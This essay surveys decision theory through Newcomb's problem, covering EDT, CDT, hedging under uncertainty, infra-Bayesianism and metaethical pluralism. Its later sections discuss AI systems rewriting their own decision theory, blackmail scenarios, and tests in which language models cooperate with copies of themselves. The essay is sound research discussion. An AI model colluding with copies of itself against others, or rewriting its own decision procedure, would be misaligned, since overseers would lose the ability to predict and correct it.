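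Assume that some rule for supposing gives both verdicts. The second verdict has to hold however much she cares about the past, so a hand-raising past can't be more likely if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down. If she raises her hand and the laws are true, she must have had a hand-raising past. So, supposing that she raises it, such a past is at least as likely as the laws are to be true. If she keeps her hand down despite a hand-raising past, the laws must be false. So, supposing that she keeps it down, the laws are at least as likely to be false as such a past is to have occurred. Together, these steps imply that she is at least as likely to be right if she denies the laws as if she endorses them, which contradicts the first verdict. Causalists must therefore give up one of the verdicts or the formula, or argue that the two cases aren't genuine decisions.

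A bigger problem for the comparison with Riemann is that the environment does not determine the part of the formula that varies. A surveyor can find α by measuring a triangle. But two agents can share every belief about a predictor, agree on the value of every outcome, and still suppose in different ways.

One could instead keep a single way of supposing and let the beliefs vary. An evidentialist might then call EDT the general theory, with the correlation between acts and states corresponding to curvature. EDT's answers match CDT's when that correlation is zero, just as Riemann's formula matches Pythagoras's theorem when α is zero. But a causalist can make the same claim for CDT, with causal influence in place of correlation, because both theories are already general rules.

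### A predictor that may be guessing

Suppose that with probability q the predictor has scanned the agent's brain and is 99% accurate, and that otherwise it tossed a coin to make its forecast. The agent knows q but doesn't know which happened.

Under EDT, her choice depends only on the forecast's overall accuracy, which is 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.49q. She takes one box if this is above Lewis's figure of 0.5005, so q must be greater than 0.0005/0.49, or about 0.00102. A 1-in-900 chance of a brain scan is therefore enough for her to take one box. Under CDT, she takes both boxes whatever q is.

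An environment-relativist might recommend EDT for worlds with predictors and CDT for worlds without them. Under the rule "use the theory that fits", the agent should take one box if the predictor scanned her and both if it tossed a coin. She cannot apply this rule because she has to choose without knowing which the predictor did.

She could follow the theory that suits the more likely environment, and take one box only if q is above 0.5. This is a poor rule if she cares about average winnings. When q is 0.4, people who take both boxes win $305,000 on average, and people who take one box win $696,000.

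She could also consider how much is at stake in each environment. After a brain scan, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. After a coin toss, two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers. Weighting these amounts by q and 1 − q favours one-boxing when q is above 0.00102, which is EDT's answer. A causalist would replace the $979,000 gain with a $1,000 loss, because she thinks taking one box costs $1,000 after a scan as well. She would then favour two-boxing whatever the value of q, which is CDT's answer. The agent therefore can't weigh the two environments without taking a side in the dispute between EDT and CDT.

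### Testing theories like medicines

One could choose a general theory by comparing how well each theory's followers do across many problems. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) recommends that decision theorists work like pharmacists, who find out what a drug does before they theorise about it. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued for something similar in game theory. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Game theorists can't derive a reason to prefer either answer, so they advise picking at random, which works half the time. Most people say "heads" and match much more often. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is a rational one, regardless of why it works.

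Greene's experiments are thought experiments. The experimenter takes a description of the agent's beliefs, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average results. She also has to decide what to vary. If she varies only the act and leaves the forecast as it was, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If she varies the agent's decision theory, starting before the brain scan, theories that recommend one-boxing do better. In the case with the coin toss, they do better whenever q is above 0.00102.

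Greene prefers to vary the theory, because it would be odd if being rational held people back. Varying the theory supports one-boxing but not EDT, whose success in Newcomb's problem doesn't carry over to other problems. When both boxes are transparent, followers of both EDT and CDT tend to end up poor. In the smoking lesion, neither the agent's choice nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so a theory that recommends against smoking only deprives her of a pleasure. A "success-first" theory, Greene's term for one that aims at the best average results, should recommend one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case.

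Greene finds none of the existing candidates fully satisfactory. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it would have been best at some earlier time. He did not say which time, although the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the forecast has been made. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to the plans she has actually made, so she takes both boxes if she first hears of the predictor when she has to choose.

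The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this by asking what the agent would have bound herself to do given only her beliefs before she had any evidence. But someone with no evidence doesn't know the date. If she interprets the question causally, and thinks there is less than about one chance in a thousand that the forecast is still to come, she will bind herself to take both boxes. Agents who follow theories that recommend one-boxing would still earn more. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, since its recommendation does not depend on when the forecast happens.

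Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene excludes problems that reward people for following a particular theory, but suspects that no theory does best on all the remaining problems. Greene applies the same standard in every situation, that the rational act is the one the most successful theory recommends, but the most successful theory can vary from one situation to another.

This is close to environment-relativism with a fixed performance measure. It avoids the problem with the coin toss, because the experimenter can treat the uncertain situation as a single environment and calculate the average. But a causalist who thinks the experimenter should vary only the act will run a different experiment and get a different winner. And if one theory does better in Newcomb's problem and another does better elsewhere, which one does better overall depends on how often each problem comes up.

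### Uncertainty about the theory itself

An agent can be unsure about decision theory as well as about the predictor. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argued that if she should take the first kind of uncertainty into account, this has consequences for the dispute between EDT and CDT. His proposal is to average the values that the theories give to an act, weighted by her confidence in each. If c is her confidence in EDT, and the rest is in CDT, then

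Value(A) = c × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − c) × (CDT's value for A)

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. An agent who is unsure which theory is right should take one box if c, her confidence in EDT, is above 0.00102. The threshold is the same as for q, the chance that the predictor scanned her brain, because the same two amounts are being compared. If she is also unsure whether the predictor scanned her brain or tossed a coin, she should take one box when q × c is above 0.00102. For instance, if q is 1%, c must be just over 10%.

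In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend this sort of hedging with cases in which one theory is indifferent between two options and the other is not. If Box A holds $980,000 and Box B may hold $1,000,000, EDT values taking both boxes and taking only Box B equally, at $990,000, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Even someone who is 90% confident in EDT seems to have good reason to take both. If Box A is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking only Box B by $980,000, so someone who is 90% confident in CDT seems to have good reason to take only Box B.

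In another of their examples, an agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Ten lives may depend on her choice. She should save the $5 under both EDT and CDT, then take one box under EDT or both boxes under CDT. Yet it seems reckless not to buy the book.

Adding up the theories' values requires a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a scale is easier to find for decision theories than for moral theories, because EDT and CDT can assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in the probabilities they use.

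They then argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. Suppose Box A holds one dose of a life-saving drug and Box B holds ten doses or none, again with a 99% accurate predictor. EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one life, so she should take one box if she is more than about 10% confident in EDT. Now suppose she is one of 1,000 people who face the same choice and are certain to choose alike. EDT then favours one-boxing by 8,800 lives, while CDT still favours two-boxing by one life because she can't affect what the others do. She now needs to be only just over 0.01% confident in EDT to take one box, and in a very large universe she might have far more than 1,000 counterparts.

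One objection is that the common scale is biased in favour of EDT. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case involving an evil twin. An agent can win $10,000 for charity from Box A and perhaps $20,000 from Box B. Her twin faces the same choice for half the money, and whatever he wins does an equal amount of harm. If the twins are sure to choose alike, EDT favours one-boxing by $9,600 counting only her boxes, but by $4,800 after subtracting the harm from his. CDT favours two-boxing by $10,000. The stakes on the common scale can therefore be higher for CDT than for EDT, though altruists probably have many more ordinary counterparts than evil ones.

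A more serious problem is that the weighting rule is itself a decision theory, and an agent can be unsure about that too. She might think she should instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely. The rule also comes in causal and evidential versions, which can disagree if her act is evidence about which theory is correct. To weigh these rules she needs a third-order theory, then a fourth-order one, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has some solution.

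Nozick suggested in 1993 that EDT and CDT both have force, and that the weights should measure how much force each has, not how likely each is to be correct. An agent could use the same formula on either interpretation of the weights, but on Nozick's there would be no single correct theory for her to be unsure about.

### Choosing by the worst case

All these calculations require a value for q, and an agent might have no good basis for choosing one. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows for this. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities when she has probabilities for them. When she doesn't, she picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the hypotheses she can't rule out.

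In the coin-toss case, suppose she refuses to put a number on q. A policy of one-boxing averages $990,000 if the predictor scans brains and $500,000 if it tosses coins. A policy of two-boxing averages $11,000 and $501,000 in the same two cases. The worst case is $500,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box. If she accepts a value for q, she averages over the two cases instead, and the threshold of 0.00102 applies again.

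Planning for the worst case can make an agent change her mind halfway through a plan. Suppose she will receive $10 if a light turns green. If it turns red, she can either take $1 or bet that a hidden ball is black and win $10 if it is. She has two hypotheses and assigns no probabilities to them. Under the first, the light turns green 90% of the time and the ball is white. Under the second, it turns green 10% of the time and the ball is black.

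| Plan if the light is red | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | $9.00 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| Take $1 | $9.10 | $1.90 | $1.90 |

She plans to bet. But if the light turns red and she ignores what she would have earned had it been green, betting pays nothing in the worst case, so she takes the $1. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by still counting those earnings, which are $9 on average under the first hypothesis and $1 under the second. Her comparison after seeing red is then the same as in the table, so she keeps to her plan.

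The theory also classifies hypotheses by how events can depend on the agent. Under a causal hypothesis, what happens can depend on her acts but not on what she would have done in other circumstances. Under an acausal hypothesis, what happens can depend in any way on her whole policy.

Pseudocausal hypotheses, which are less familiar, each describe complete histories, including what the agent does. Her policy matters because it can contradict some of these histories. The theory assigns an enormous reward to any contradiction, so a history that her policy contradicts is never the worst case. With an infallible predictor and an opaque Box B, there are two possible histories. In one, the predictor expects one-boxing and she takes only Box B, which contains $1 million. In the other, it expects two-boxing and she takes both boxes for $1,000. A policy of one-boxing contradicts the second history,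 so her worst case is $1 million, compared with $1,000 under a policy of two-boxing.

If both boxes are transparent and the predictor is infallible, a pseudocausal hypothesis isn't enough. Suppose the agent would leave Box A if she saw that Box B was full. A history in which she finds Box B empty and takes the $1,000 is consistent with this policy, because she never sees a full box. Only an acausal hypothesis can rule out that history for agents with her policy. For a single acausal hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian rule gives the same answers as UDT.

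This is the closest decision theory has come to Riemann's framework. The rule for choosing stays the same, while how the world responds to the agent varies from one environment to another.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested the rule on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program could choose to take one box with any probability p. A predictor of accuracy a read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The program's average payoff was therefore

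10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, increases the average payoff when 10(2a − 1) is greater than 1, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This holds when a is above 0.55. In the simulations, the program always took one box above that accuracy and always took both below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. If the predictor guesses at random, one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing $6.

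So one algorithm can make the switch that a relativist would make by changing theories. But EDT recommends the same choices as the infra-Bayesian rule at every accuracy, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer that rule to EDT. The researchers also gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn about the environment and the worst-case part of its rule had no effect.

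Another experiment by the same team did test that part. A program repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid 1 unit 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better machine also occasionally produced a loss of 1,000 units. The researchers measured how far each program fell short of the best it could have done with full knowledge of the world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian program had a median shortfall of 9.6 units, while an ordinary Bayesian program built on the false assumption that only 1% were risky had a median shortfall of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, so that the Bayesian program's assumption was correct, the shortfalls were 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian program and 0.4 for the Bayesian one. The infra-Bayesian program's caution made it do worse when most worlds were safe, so which of these general rules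 does better depends on the environment too.

### A choice between general rules

The rules give very different advice about the predictor that may have tossed a coin:

| Rule | When the agent takes one box |
|---|---|
| EDT | q is above 0.00102 |
| CDT | Never |
| The theory for the likelier environment | q is above 0.5 |
| MacAskill's average, with confidence c in EDT | q × c is above 0.00102 |
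| Worst case over both environments, ignoring q | Always |

If one of these rules is correct, it applies whether the agent faces a predictor, doesn't face one, or can't tell. It is then the correct decision theory in every environment, which is a problem for environment-relativism. CDT might still be "correct" for worlds without predictors, but only in the sense that it gives the same answers as that rule there, just as Euclid's geometry is good enough for measuring a field.

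If no rule is uniquely correct, the original dispute starts again between the general rules. The relativist can't settle it by describing the environment more fully, because the agent's uncertainty about the predictor is part of the problem. Telling the agent whether the predictor tossed a coin would give her a different problem. The relativist could say that each rule is correct relative to an attitude to risk, or to a view about what to hold fixed, but those are facts about the agent or her standards, not her environment.

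Riemann also had to choose between general frameworks. His formula for short lengths uses the square root of a second-degree expression. He noted that one could instead use the fourth root of a fourth-degree expression, but set this aside because it would take a lot of work and add little to the understanding of space. He also warned that the usual assumptions might fail at very small distances, and said that physicists ought to drop them there if that made phenomena simpler to explain. That test can't decide between EDT and CDT, because they predict the same phenomena.

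## What remains to be chosen once every conditional answer is known

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes knows every conditional answer about her situation, including what each decision theory recommends, how much its followers earn by any performance measure, and how the predictor works. She still has to choose between taking one box and taking two. By contrast, someone who knows what follows from each set of geometric axioms, and which axioms describe physical space, has no comparable choice left to make about parallel lines.

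Environment-relativism relies on the idea that once we know what follows from each theory, calling one of them "correct" adds no information. Clarke-Doane accepts this idea for pure geometry but argues that it fails for questions about what to do. This argument is a problem for environment-relativism.

### Ought and ought*

The argument starts from pluralism, the view that many rival theories of a subject are each true of their own objects. Almost everyone is a pluralist about pure geometry. Two people who disagree about the parallel postulate can agree to use the word "line" in different senses. If they then asked which lines are real, they would only be asking how people use the word.

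Clarke-Doane then supposes that pluralism is true of ethics too. The example is whether to kill one person to save five:

1. We ought to kill the one.
2. There is another property, much like the one we call "ought", by whose standard we should let the five die. Call it ought*. We ought* not to kill the one, and neither property is more fundamental than the other.
3. Someone who knows both of these facts can still wonder whether to kill the one.
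4. If some information settles a question, that information together with a further fact settles it too.
5. So the fact that we ought to kill the one doesn't settle whether to do it, even for someone who has never heard of ought*.

The fourth step resembles weakening, the law of logic that adding premises to a valid argument can't make it invalid. Clarke-Doane admits that the law doesn't strictly apply, because "whether to kill the one" is not a statement that could follow from anything. He concludes that the remaining question is the practical one of what to do, not a question about any fact, including facts about what we ought to do. Pluralism can't remove this question because "we can only do one thing".

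Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that someone can know every natural fact about an act, such as that it produces the most pleasure, and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane extends the argument to facts about goodness and obligation themselves.

Clarke-Doane argues that the question of what to do would remain open even if a single ought were metaphysically special. If being special is descriptive, he says, learning that an ought is special is like learning that it is brown, and Moore's argument applies. If it is normative, there is also a rival feature, special*, and the same question arises again. The philosopher Ramon Das objects that pluralism about mathematics also leaves open the practical question of which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane agrees, but replies that nobody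 expects to learn what to do from mathematics, whereas answering that question is the main purpose of ethics.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggests that "ought" may have no rivals. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that the argument doesn't need any. On this view, settling what to do is itself an act, and someone who sees a child drowning can decide to help without first checking whether helping would be good. So it makes sense to ask whether to consult facts about goodness, even if there is only one kind.

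The third step is the easiest to doubt. Berry suggests in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* that someone who understands the word "ought" can't sincerely accept that she ought to do something without intending to do it, unless she is conflicted or weak-willed. If hearing about ought* makes her hesitate, she is reconsidering what she ought to do. This is a good objection to Clarke-Doane's claim that normative facts leave the practical question open. It matters less for decision theory, because someone who knows what CDT and EDT each recommend still has a question to settle, whether we call it what she ought to do or what to do.

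### Eklund's criticisms

In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) takes the threat from pluralism seriously but thinks Clarke-Doane hasn't identified a kind of pluralism that would produce it.

Clarke-Doane wrote in 2015 that, if pluralism is true, the view that we ought to do something and the view that we ought not to do it are equally true. Eklund points out that the two views contradict each other, so at most one is true. Pluralism only adds that there is a second property, ought*. A person could accept this and keep doing what she ought to do. She may care more about what she ought to do than about which mathematical objects are the sets.

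Some rival oughts clearly don't matter. Eklund defines ought+ as the same as ought, except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. If there are things we ought to do, there are almost certainly things we ought+ to do. But this gives us no reason to hesitate to help someone cross on a Thursday, so the existence of a rival ought can't be enough reason to reconsider a decision.

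Eklund also worries that the pluralism is trivial. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether there are many kinds of sets. But utilitarians and their opponents can agree that some acts maximise happiness and that some acts conform to certain maxims. They disagree about which of these properties, if either, is rightness.

His solution uses what he calls a concept's normative role, the part of its use that gives it its place in practical deliberation. He imagines a community that speaks a language much like English, in which the word "ought" guides decisions exactly as ours does but applies to different acts. He suggests that a form of pluralism would matter only if it allowed words with the same normative role to refer to different properties. Ought+ would be a serious rival only if some possible word with the normative role of "ought" referred to it.

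If such a community is possible, there seems to be a further question about whether to use its concept or ours. Eklund finds this question very hard to state. We ought, in our sense of "ought", to use our concept, but we ought*, in the other community's sense, to use theirs. If we avoid both words and describe the concepts in neutral terms, we are no longer asking what to do. He concludes only that some realists are committed to saying that there is a further question and that it has a correct answer. One could avoid the problem by arguing that any two words with the same normative role must refer to the same property.

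He is also not convinced by Clarke-Doane's appeal to the fact that we can only do one thing, which he calls "forced uniqueness". This fact means that anyone who deliberates has to end up with a single answer, but not that everyone has to reach the same answer or that any answer is correct.

### Two oughts in front of two boxes

These philosophers' arguments seem to apply to Newcomb's problem, though none of them discusses it. An agent facing a 99% accurate predictor can know that she "evidentially ought" (by EDT's standard) to take one box and "causally ought" (by CDT's) to take both without having decided what to do.

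Eklund's worry about triviality is more damaging to environment-relativism than to Clarke-Doane's view. Both sides already agree that one-boxing has the higher evidential value and two-boxing the higher causal value. A relativist who says that one-boxing is evidentially right and two-boxing is causally right therefore says nothing that either side denies.

Causalists could also say that the evidential ought exists in the same uninteresting way as ought+ and the ought of someone who always picks the first option in alphabetical order. Evidentialists could say the same about the causal ought. Each side would be right that the existence of the other's ought doesn't refute its own view. But many careful people have used the causal and evidential oughts to decide what to do, and nobody has a comparable reason to take the alphabetical one seriously.

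Under Eklund's test, it matters whether causalists and evidentialists have two concepts with the same normative role or one concept and different beliefs about it. He counts a role only if a word has it by convention, not because of what its users believe. The evidence favours a single concept. Both sides use the word "rational", argue with each other about it, and sometimes change their minds, as Jeffrey did about his own formula. People using a word in two senses would normally stop arguing once somebody pointed this out.

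If there is only one concept of rationality, the dispute is an ordinary disagreement in which at least one side is mistaken, unless there is no fact about what is rational. We can't work out which side is mistaken from the fact that each person must make a single choice. Every participant in Newcomb's problem has to take a definite number of boxes, but they don't all have to take the same number.

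### Building an agent

Schwarz separated the engineer's question, which design would do best in a given environment, from the agent's own.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why the engineer's question is easier. When we describe a decision problem from outside, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so we can put different agents in its place and see which does best. An embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about, can't do this with itself. It will take only one action, and it can't observe what would have happened if a different agent had been in its place.

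One example is a pair of robots with the same source code and the same experiences. Either robot might reason as though it controlled both robots or only one, depending on what it counts as "itself". An engineer writing the program doesn't have to decide this, because whatever she writes will run in both robots.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a card game in which the engineer and the agent would choose differently. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and his payoffs make it best for him to answer honestly. Alice loses p² dollars. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks.

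Suppose Alice gets a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always one-half and she always loses 25 cents. An engineer would therefore build Alice to hide every card, although once she holds a low card, she would save 25 cents by showing it.

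*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives several cases involving AI systems. In one, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under CDT the copies defect, and under EDT they cooperate.

In another, a system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code can predict it perfectly, and she finds out whether there is a scandal. She will send the system a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse, but not otherwise. She explains all this in the message.

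A system that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message, and loses $100 million, in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal. A system that follows CDT refuses, since paying can't prevent a scandal that has already happened, so it gets the message only when there is a scandal.

The third case is a version of mechanical blackmail. The researcher can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she expects to be paid. The average results are as follows:

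| | System follows CDT | System follows EDT | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Gets 1 | Gets 2 | Gets 2 by cooperating |
| Message about a scandal | Loses $0.6 million | Loses $100.2 million | Loses $0.6 million by refusing |
| Threat to release a virus | Loses $100 million | Loses $100 million | Loses nothing by refusing |

Environment-relativism does much better here than it did with the agent's own choice. If an engineer must install either CDT or EDT and wants the highest average payoff, her choice should depend on which of these situations the system will face. Causalists and evidentialists can agree about this, because her choice of program causally affects what the researcher or the copy does. Sjölander's policy-maker, who chooses a decision theory for a whole population, is in a similar position.

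The environment in these cases can include the engineers themselves. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the system to. A system built to cooperate then averages 1.8 and one built to defect averages 1.2. The programmers also do better with the cooperative system, averaging 2.1 instead of 0.9. But a system that follows CDT will defect once the programmers have made their prediction.

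The last column of the table shows that one design can match or beat both CDT and EDT in all three cases by following the best policy for each. An engineer who could build it would not need to match a theory to an environment. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT, which is meant to be such a design, makes sense only if an earlier version of the agent could foresee every situation. A realistic agent will think of possibilities that neither it nor its engineer had considered. This is Binmore's point about large worlds, and because of it engineers may have to settle for a simpler rule that suits the environments they expect.

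The other limit is that engineers make choices too. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an engineer who can reprogram one of the two systems after the copying should make it defect, because the other system will not change. This is clearly right if nobody else will reprogram the other system. But suppose a second engineer, who thinks the same way, is about to make the same decision about the other copy. The two engineers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and they can't agree on what to build without settling the dispute between CDT and EDT.

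### Programs that rewrite themselves

A capable AI system could examine how it makes decisions, notice where it does badly, and replace its decision theory, so an engineer might hope to leave the choice of theory to the system. Soares and Fallenstein argue that such a system would improve but would not necessarily end up with a satisfactory theory.

Suppose a system that follows CDT learns that somebody is about to copy it and that it will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it can cause both systems to cooperate by rewriting itself, so under CDT it does. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because the change would no longer affect the other system, even though the other system is considering the same change and will reach the same decision.

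A system that uses CDT should rewrite itself to follow, from then on, whatever plan has the best causal consequences as judged at the time of the rewrite. It would then do well in problems like Newcomb's that start after the rewrite, but still do badly in those that started earlier.

Suppose a system starts running on Monday and immediately rewrites itself in this way. If a predictor reads its code on Tuesday, the system takes one box, because the rewrite caused the predictor to expect this. If a predictor made its forecast on Sunday from a copy of the code, the system takes both boxes, because nothing it did on Monday could affect that forecast. It will probably find Box B empty. A system that started with UDT would take one box in both cases.

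Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this difference. In their "retro blackmail" case, a researcher has the system's original source code and threatens to release the same virus as before. The system can rewrite itself after she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. It would do best to make itself refuse to pay, because she could predict that change from the original code and would then leave the system alone.

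But under CDT, the system reasons that it can't affect what she finds in the old code. If she already expects it to pay, she will release the virus anyway, and refusing will cost $150 million instead of $100 million. So it stays willing to pay. If it is certain that she will release the virus, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse, because it thinks that change would cost $50 million.

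The starting theory therefore permanently affects how the system treats predictions based on its past. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way. These effects matter mainly because software developers usually keep old versions of a system.

This differs from Eklund's imaginary communities, where each group's "ought" supports its own use. A follower of CDT may want to stop following it, but she would replace it with something other than EDT or UDT. Two systems that start with different theories could each improve as much as they want to, by their own standards, and still disagree about whether to pay a blackmailer.

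### What reflective systems could agree on

Advanced AI systems that thought about decision theory for long enough could probably agree on what each theory recommends in a fully described problem, how much its followers would earn, and what would happen if an engineer installed it. They could also investigate their surroundings and find out how accurate a predictor is or whether changing their own code would change its forecasts.

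Even facts about the surroundings can be hard to learn by experiment. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that occasionally tries a random action to find out what happens applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what sort of agent it is. If the agent steals something in one of its random experiments, the theft may look profitable because the interviewer may not have foreseen it. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would have seen this and not hired it. Before the agent can use the result, it has to decide whether it wants to know the effect of a single random theft or of routine stealing.

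Systems that agree about all these facts could still disagree about the measure, just as Gallow's Erica and Chloe accept the same averages but compare them differently. If there is a fact about which measure is rational, every system might discover it by reasoning further. If there isn't, the systems could end up with different measures without any of them having made a mistake.

### How language models answer

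Language models offer some early evidence, because researchers can test what a model knows about decision theory separately from which theory it favours. The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) has 407 questions that test reasoning about predictors and copies and 130 that ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take one box. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports accuracy only for the first group, because the questions in the second have no objectively correct answers.

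*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions in the first group correctly, where random guessing would score 40%. So at least one model already gets nearly all the conditional answers on this test right.

In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, seven leading language models from different companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, also from 2026, found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably, as Oesterheld and colleagues had found in 2025.

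This is weak evidence that the models are beginning to converge on the correct theory, because their answers are not independent. Companies train the models on overlapping text, which includes many arguments for one-boxing. FDT also recommends one-boxing, so the models may not be converging on EDT in particular.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models play a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar they are to the other player. The stated similarity score ranged from 0% to 100%, and each model answered ten times at each score. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

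Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven answers out of ten, but never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating only slightly more often as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated for selfish reasons. They often argued that a similar player would make the same choice, and rarely mentioned the players' total payoff. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as something it couldn't influence, as a causalist would. So models with the same information about their surroundings gave opposite answers, although some of the difference could come from ability or training rather than a considered view about decision theory.

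The models also had to interpret the similarity score. Many treated 60% as a 60% chance that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example, cooperating is worth 1.2 on either assumption. Defecting is worth 1 on the first assumption and 1.8 on the second, so an evidentialist would cooperate only on the first.

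Kundu and colleagues propose a rule to describe this kind of reasoning. Suppose two players both plan to cooperate, and one of them considers defecting. Let b be the chance that the other would switch too, and suppose that otherwise the other would stick to the plan. With the same payoffs, defecting is then worth

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

Cooperating is worth 2, so neither player gains by switching if b is at least one-half. When b is zero, the rule becomes the standard one in game theory, in which each player considers changing only her own choice. When b is one, the players choose whatever is best for them if everyone chooses it.

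This looks like another version of Riemann's formula, with similarity in place of curvature. But the environment alone doesn't determine b, just as it doesn't determine the part that varies in Joyce's formula. A causalist would set b at zero even for an exact copy.

The models' behaviour also depended on things that should not matter under either theory. Three sometimes cooperated when the instructions mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. These models had no stable rule for deciding when another player's choice is correlated with their own.

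Developers could also influence a model's choice by how they reward it in training. Suppose they collect ten answers to a prisoner's dilemma from one model, eight cooperating and two defecting, and score each against the other nine. With the same payoffs, a cooperating answer averages about 1.6 and a defecting answer about 2.8. Rewarding the higher-scoring answers would push the model towards defecting every time, for a score of 1. If the developers instead rewarded the model for the group's average score, it would learn to cooperate every time, for a score of 2. In each case, the developers would have chosen the measure before the model could reflect on it.
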